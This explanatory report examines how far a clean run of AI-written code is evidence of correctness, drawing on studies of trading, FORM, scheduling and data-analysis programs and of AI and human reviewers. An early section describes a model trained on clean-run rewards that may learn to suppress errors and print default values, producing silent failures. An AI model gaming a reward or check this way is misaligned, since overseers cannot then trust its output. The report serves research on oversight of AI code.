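Suppose a developer trains a model by giving it one point for each clean run. The 100 programs in the manager's test, with 60 correct and 10 silent failures, would earn 70 points. Training could raise this to 100 in two ways. The model could learn to write the 30 crashing programs correctly, making 90 of the 100 correct. Or it could learn to catch every error and print a default value such as zero, leaving 60 correct. Either way, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1, since every wrong program now runs cleanly. An overseer should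 have 90% confidence in the first model's programs and 60% in the second's, but she can't tell from clean runs which model she has.

The reward doesn't favour the first way over the second, and the second is probably easier to learn, because the same few lines of error handling work in almost any program. Parris gives a similar, untested explanation for the suppressed errors in AI-written code.

A developer can instead filter the training data by having a model write many programs, discarding those that crash, and training the next model on the rest. The likelihood ratio measures how much this improves the data. The filter would raise the correct share of Zhang and colleagues' 700 programs from 51% to 85%. It would discard none of Opus 5.5's trading programs, so the next model would learn from 55 silent failures as if they were good examples. It would discard 11 of GPT-5.4-mini's trading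 programs and keep 189, of which 75% are wrong.

Some existing models have been trained this way, but their results don't isolate the effect of that training. Lian and colleagues tested SIRL-Qwen2.5-32B, which they describe as trained with the solver's execution status as a reward. It solved 53.2% of the problems in MAMO-ComplexLP, compared with 40.4% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of similar size. On IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems, it solved slightly fewer, 40.0% against 43.0%. Neither model produced a feasible solution to any of the retail problems, so SIRL had not learned from this reward to write running programs for unfamiliar, complicated problems. The two models are also based on different versions of Qwen and differ in the rest of their training. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model, rewarding one for clean runs and the other for correct results,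 and compare how often each fails silently.

Most of the training data for Chargeishvili's small FORM model had passed such a filter, but the training also taught the model the language, so the model's results don't show the filter's effect either.

### When a clean run is still good evidence

A clean run remains informative when a model makes many mistakes that the language or its tools will catch. In FORM, for example, GLM-5.2 solved nine (22%) of the 41 tutorial tasks that Chargeishvili could check. Of its programs that ran, between 64% and 82% were correct, depending on how many were for the three tasks he couldn't check. A clean run therefore had a likelihood ratio of at least 6. GLM-5.3 solved about as many tasks, but many more of its wrong programs ran, so its ratio was only between 2 and 2.5.

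A strict language can have the same effect with a stronger model. In the scheduling study by Wang, Song and colleagues, a solution from one of GPT-5.3-Codex's MiniZinc programs raised confidence from 52% to 92%, a likelihood ratio of about 11. In plain Python, the ratio was about 2.5.

How much a clean run should raise confidence depends on whether the tools reject the kinds of mistakes the model makes, and an unusual language doesn't guarantee that they will. SMT-LIB and PDDL are at least as specialized as MiniZinc, but Vaccarino and colleagues found that 957 of 1,088 wrong translations into SMT-LIB ran, as did all 187 wrong translations into PDDL. The likelihood ratios are 1.1 and 1. A planning problem with the wrong goal, for example, is still a valid planning problem.

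A failed run is much stronger evidence than a clean one. If correct programs always run, a program that crashes is incorrect, however confident the overseer was beforehand. At the very least, a run that crashes before printing a result leaves her with no number to rely on.

But a correct program can crash on a computer that lacks a library it needs. Zhang and colleagues discovered this when they tested two more models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4, in a new sandbox. They installed the libraries listed in their own documentation, but the list was incomplete, and many programs stopped because a common library was missing. After they added the libraries from the original computer, 31 more programs ran, and 30 of them were correct. A crash before the libraries were added was therefore weak evidence that a program was wrong, since about 22% of the programs that crashed were correct.

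Wang and colleagues found the opposite. Their test stopped any program that stored text or an empty value in the memory it carried from one step to the next. When they relaxed this rule, the share of programs from Qwen2.5-Coder 32B that ran rose from 60.1% to 70.6%, but most of the additional programs that ran were silent failures. Breaking the rule was usually a sign that the rest of the program was wrong too, whereas a missing library was almost no evidence about the program's logic. An overseer should read the error message before deciding whether to discard a program or to install a library and run it again.

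## Do reviewers notice when a program that ran is wrong?

A clean run produces no error message, so a reviewer has to find any remaining mistake by reading the program. The manager could read the five lines, ask a colleague who knows Python, or give them to a second AI model. Researchers have tested both AI and human reviewers, though they have measured the AI reviewers' mistakes more precisely.

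### An AI judge that approved everything

Wang and colleagues compared AI-written trading programs step by step with the originals, and also tested whether an AI reader would have caught the silent failures. They used a judge from QuantCode-Bench, an earlier benchmark of trading programs. A judge is a language model that reads a request and a program and decides whether the program does what was requested. Here the judge was Claude Sonnet 4, without an extended reasoning step. It received the trader's message and the code, but not the original program.

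The judge approved all 200 of Opus 5.5's programs, including the 55 silent failures. It also approved all 163 of the GPT-5.4-mini programs it read before the researchers' budget ran out, including 120 silent failures.

To check that the judge wasn't approving everything, the researchers gave it seven programs written for a task with a different kind of buying signal. It rejected all seven, so it could recognize a program that used the wrong strategy, even though it didn't catch mistakes in programs that used the right one.

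The judge approved every correct program and every silent failure, so its approval had a likelihood ratio of 1, as did a clean run of one of Opus 5.5's programs. Neither should make an overseer more confident that a program is correct, though together they may look like two independent checks.

QuantCode-Bench uses this judge as its final check. The best models get 70–76% of their programs approved on the first try and 95–98% after repeated repairs. Some of the approved programs may be silent failures, but the benchmark has no reference programs that would reveal them.

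### A judge with a checklist

Chargeishvili also used an AI judge, for 32 open-ended tasks in the algebra language FORM. The judge was GLM-5.2, again without extended reasoning, but it was given more information. For each task it received two to six specific requirements, such as the correct sign in a certain step. It also had a factsheet listing FORM's real built-in functions and common pitfalls. A program passed only if it met every requirement.

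Twenty-two of the tasks had only one correct output, so FORM could check the judge's verdicts on them. It confirmed 36 of the judge's 38 passes (95%): 11 of 11 for the small trained model, 13 of 14 for GLM-5.3 and 12 of 13 for DeepSeek-V4 Flash. In the trading study, only 188 of the judge's 363 approvals (52%) went to programs that matched the original closely enough.

A judge can have all its passes confirmed and still reject correct programs. The judge here rejected no correct programs from these three models, which solved 11, 13 and 12 of the 22 tasks, the same as their confirmed passes. But it must have rejected at least one of GLM-5.2's own correct programs, because it passed only 10 of them across all 32 tasks, while FORM's check found 11 correct on the 22 tasks alone. That program may have produced the right output without meeting one of the listed requirements.

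| Programs | Judge approved | Judge did not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Trading, correct (Wang and colleagues) | 188 | 0 |
| Trading, silent failures | 175 | 0 |
| Trading, written for another task | 0 | 7 |
| FORM, correct, three models (Chargeishvili) | 36 | 0 |
| FORM, wrong, three models | 2 | 28 |

The 28 in the last row may overstate how well the FORM judge did, because a program that didn't run failed automatically and the study doesn't report how many of the 28 failed that way. An overseer can conclude that this judge's approval was reliable on these tasks, but not that it caught most of the silent failures.

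### What might explain the difference?

The two studies used different judges, languages, tasks and instructions, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Still, some explanations are plausible.

One is that the trading programs' mistakes depend on what happens over a long run. A FORM program transforms an expression and stops. A trading program runs about 70,000 times on two years of prices, and carries some values forward from each step to the next. Consider two ways to write a stop 5% below the purchase price:

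```python
stop = entry_price * 0.95
stop = current_price * 0.95
```

The second line is correct if the program runs it only at purchase, when the two prices are the same. If the program runs it at every step, it produces the falling stop that Wang and colleagues found in some programs. A reader who only looks for a 5% stop will find one either way, so she has to work out when the line runs to see the mistake.

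The FORM judge's checklist may also have helped. The FORM judge had to consider each requirement separately, whereas the trading judge used the same general instructions for every task. The FORM judge's factsheet also described mistakes that look harmless to someone used to Python. In one of Chargeishvili's examples, a program was supposed to add up the powers of x from x to x⁵ in a loop, but it ran cleanly and printed only x⁵. The same loop would have worked in Python, but in FORM a repeated definition replaces the earlier one unless the program finishes the previous step first.

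Reviewers can't see some mistakes in code unless they know a rule that the code doesn't state. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI reviewers read five short Python functions, each with one planted bug. They caught a bug between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on how obscure the relevant rule was. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five reviews of it, the AI commented on whether the data were sorted, missed the wrong method, and declared the function correct. Detection rates for a panel of four AI reviewers, built on models from three companies, also ranged from 0% to 100%. Five functions are too few to give a general detection rate, but the clinic's program has the same problem, because a reviewer who doesn't know how the clinic wants to count patient D would see nothing wrong with `mean()`.

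Models may also read a program for what its author probably meant it to do. In 2024, *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues) tested models on an equal mix of correct programs and wrong ones that were plausible enough to pass weak checks. Three of the models, including GPT-3.5, judged about 60% of the programs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 judged about 80% correctly. In a separate test, the models had to predict a program's output from its code alone. For wrong programs, the weaker models often predicted what the correct version would have printed. These models are now old, but Sonnet 4 might have made a similar mistake with the stops, by recognizing a familiar pattern and assuming it behaved as usual.

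That study found no sign that models were worse at judging their own programs than other models' programs. So having a different model review the code may not be enough to expose its mistakes.

A reviewer can also notice a defect and approve the program anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches (proposed changes to existing software). At high effort, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have thought that the request didn't require the behaviour the patch got wrong. An overseer may know that the behaviour matters, so she should read the reviewer's comments as well as its verdict.

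### Do people do better?

Many human reviewers never open the code. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, and several were impressed that the AI had examined the authors' code. One said that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the code, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong. These are individual comments, and another scientist admitted not having read all the code needed to confirm the AI's point.

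The study closest to the manager's situation is *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 22 people who analysed data at a large software company to check answers from Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that writes and runs programs. Each person saw the question, a detailed statement of what the questioner wanted, the code, a plain-English explanation, and tables of the data at each stage. Eight of the ten main tasks contained a mistake. In one, someone asked how many items bought in November had been returned, and the AI counted every unit returned, although the question was about distinct products.

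The researchers wanted to see how people check an analysis, so they don't report a detection rate. But they list the steps of all 52 checks, including whether the person noticed a possible problem. Counting from that list gives:

| Analysis | Checks | Noticed a possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 39 | 28 (72%) |
| Correct | 13 | 6 (46%) |

Noticing a problem was only modest evidence of a mistake, since it happened about 1.6 times as often with wrong analyses as with correct ones. A person who noticed a problem could still reach the wrong verdict by worrying about the wrong thing or deciding that a real problem didn't matter. The 72% may also be higher than the rate in ordinary work, because the researchers had warned everyone that code could run and still be wrong, and had begun with a practice task that contained a mistake.

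In 41 of the 52 checks, people first looked at what the AI had done. They often turned to the data after something seemed wrong. This order can mislead. In the task about returned items, one participant went through the data by hand but used the AI's explanation and code to decide what the answer should be, then declared the AI's result correct when it matched. Another was sceptical of a table of flights at first, but became more confident after comparing it with the AI's explanation and code.

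Reviewers could find errors that were hard to see in the code by looking at the data themselves. In a task about the best-rated Nivea products, the program missed "Nivea Men", which the table listed as a separate brand. One participant found it by browsing the table. People also tended to spot mistakes faster when the AI had stated its assumptions, such as how it interpreted a column of hotel rankings.

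*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer experiment, measured how well students repaired programs they already knew were wrong. It studied 917 students on an introductory programming course, over 2,636 sessions. When the AI wrote a correct program, the system usually replaced it with a version that ran but contained a small bug. After seeing the program fail its tests, students were more likely to edit the code directly when the bug was planted than when their own request had produced a faulty program, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. An overseer with a clean run and no tests doesn't get the warning that the failed tests gave these students.

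### Does a clean run make people more trusting?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of seeing a successful run. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) comes closest. In its experiment, only some programmers had an editor that displayed the values inside a program as it ran. Six attempts to check the AI's suggestions failed, all in the group without the display. In three of them, the programmer accepted a suggestion that was only mostly correct, and one of those three had never run the code. In the other three, the programmer ran out of time to finish checking. The difference between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.206). Even a real difference would show the benefit of seeing more of what happens during a run, not the effect of learning that a run succeeded.

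Surveys suggest that people's trust in an AI tool depends on what they think of its output. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. After extended use, 57% of the 28 whose trust had risen mentioned its correct code, and 54% of the 26 whose trust had fallen mentioned its incorrect code. The results don't show how often students had taken a clean run as proof that the code was correct. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study of office workers in which those with more confidence in an AI tool examined its output less. If a clean run raises confidence, it might also discourage checking, but that is a guess.

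In a simple, direct test, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same mix of correct and wrong programs and show only one group the output and exit status. If that group approved more of the wrong programs that ran without errors, seeing the clean runs would have made them too trusting.

### What to ask about the patient program

A reviewer of the clinic's program should work out what the answer should be before looking at how the program computes it. Otherwise she may base her expectations on the program, as the participant with the returned items did.

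1. **Which patients?** The manager means those referred in March 2026, so the program should keep A, B, C and D and leave out E.
2. **Which rule for the blank?** She can leave D out, which gives 20.0, or count the 60 days so far, which gives 30.0. She could also report both the average of the completed waits and the fact that one patient is still waiting.
3. **Which file?** The table is dated 9 May 2026. D may have had an appointment since then, or a clerk may have forgotten to enter one. The appointment book can settle both points, and whether any March referrals are missing from the table.
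4. **Does the code do that?** In this file, the third line keeps the right four patients, and the fourth leaves D out.

The first two questions deserve attention because data-analysis assistants often get these things wrong. *MUSE* (2026), which tested a tool for supervising such assistants, found that 56% of their mistakes were unchecked assumptions about what the data meant or how they were organized. Another 16% came from not looking into missing data. Yet participants paid less attention to the tool's warnings about what the data meant than to its other warnings.

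The manager's answers can also serve as a checklist for an AI reviewer, like the one in the FORM study. If she only asks "Does this program answer my question?", the reviewer has to guess how she wants to treat D. Asking "Does it count D at 60 days?" removes the guesswork, and the correct answer for the original program is no.
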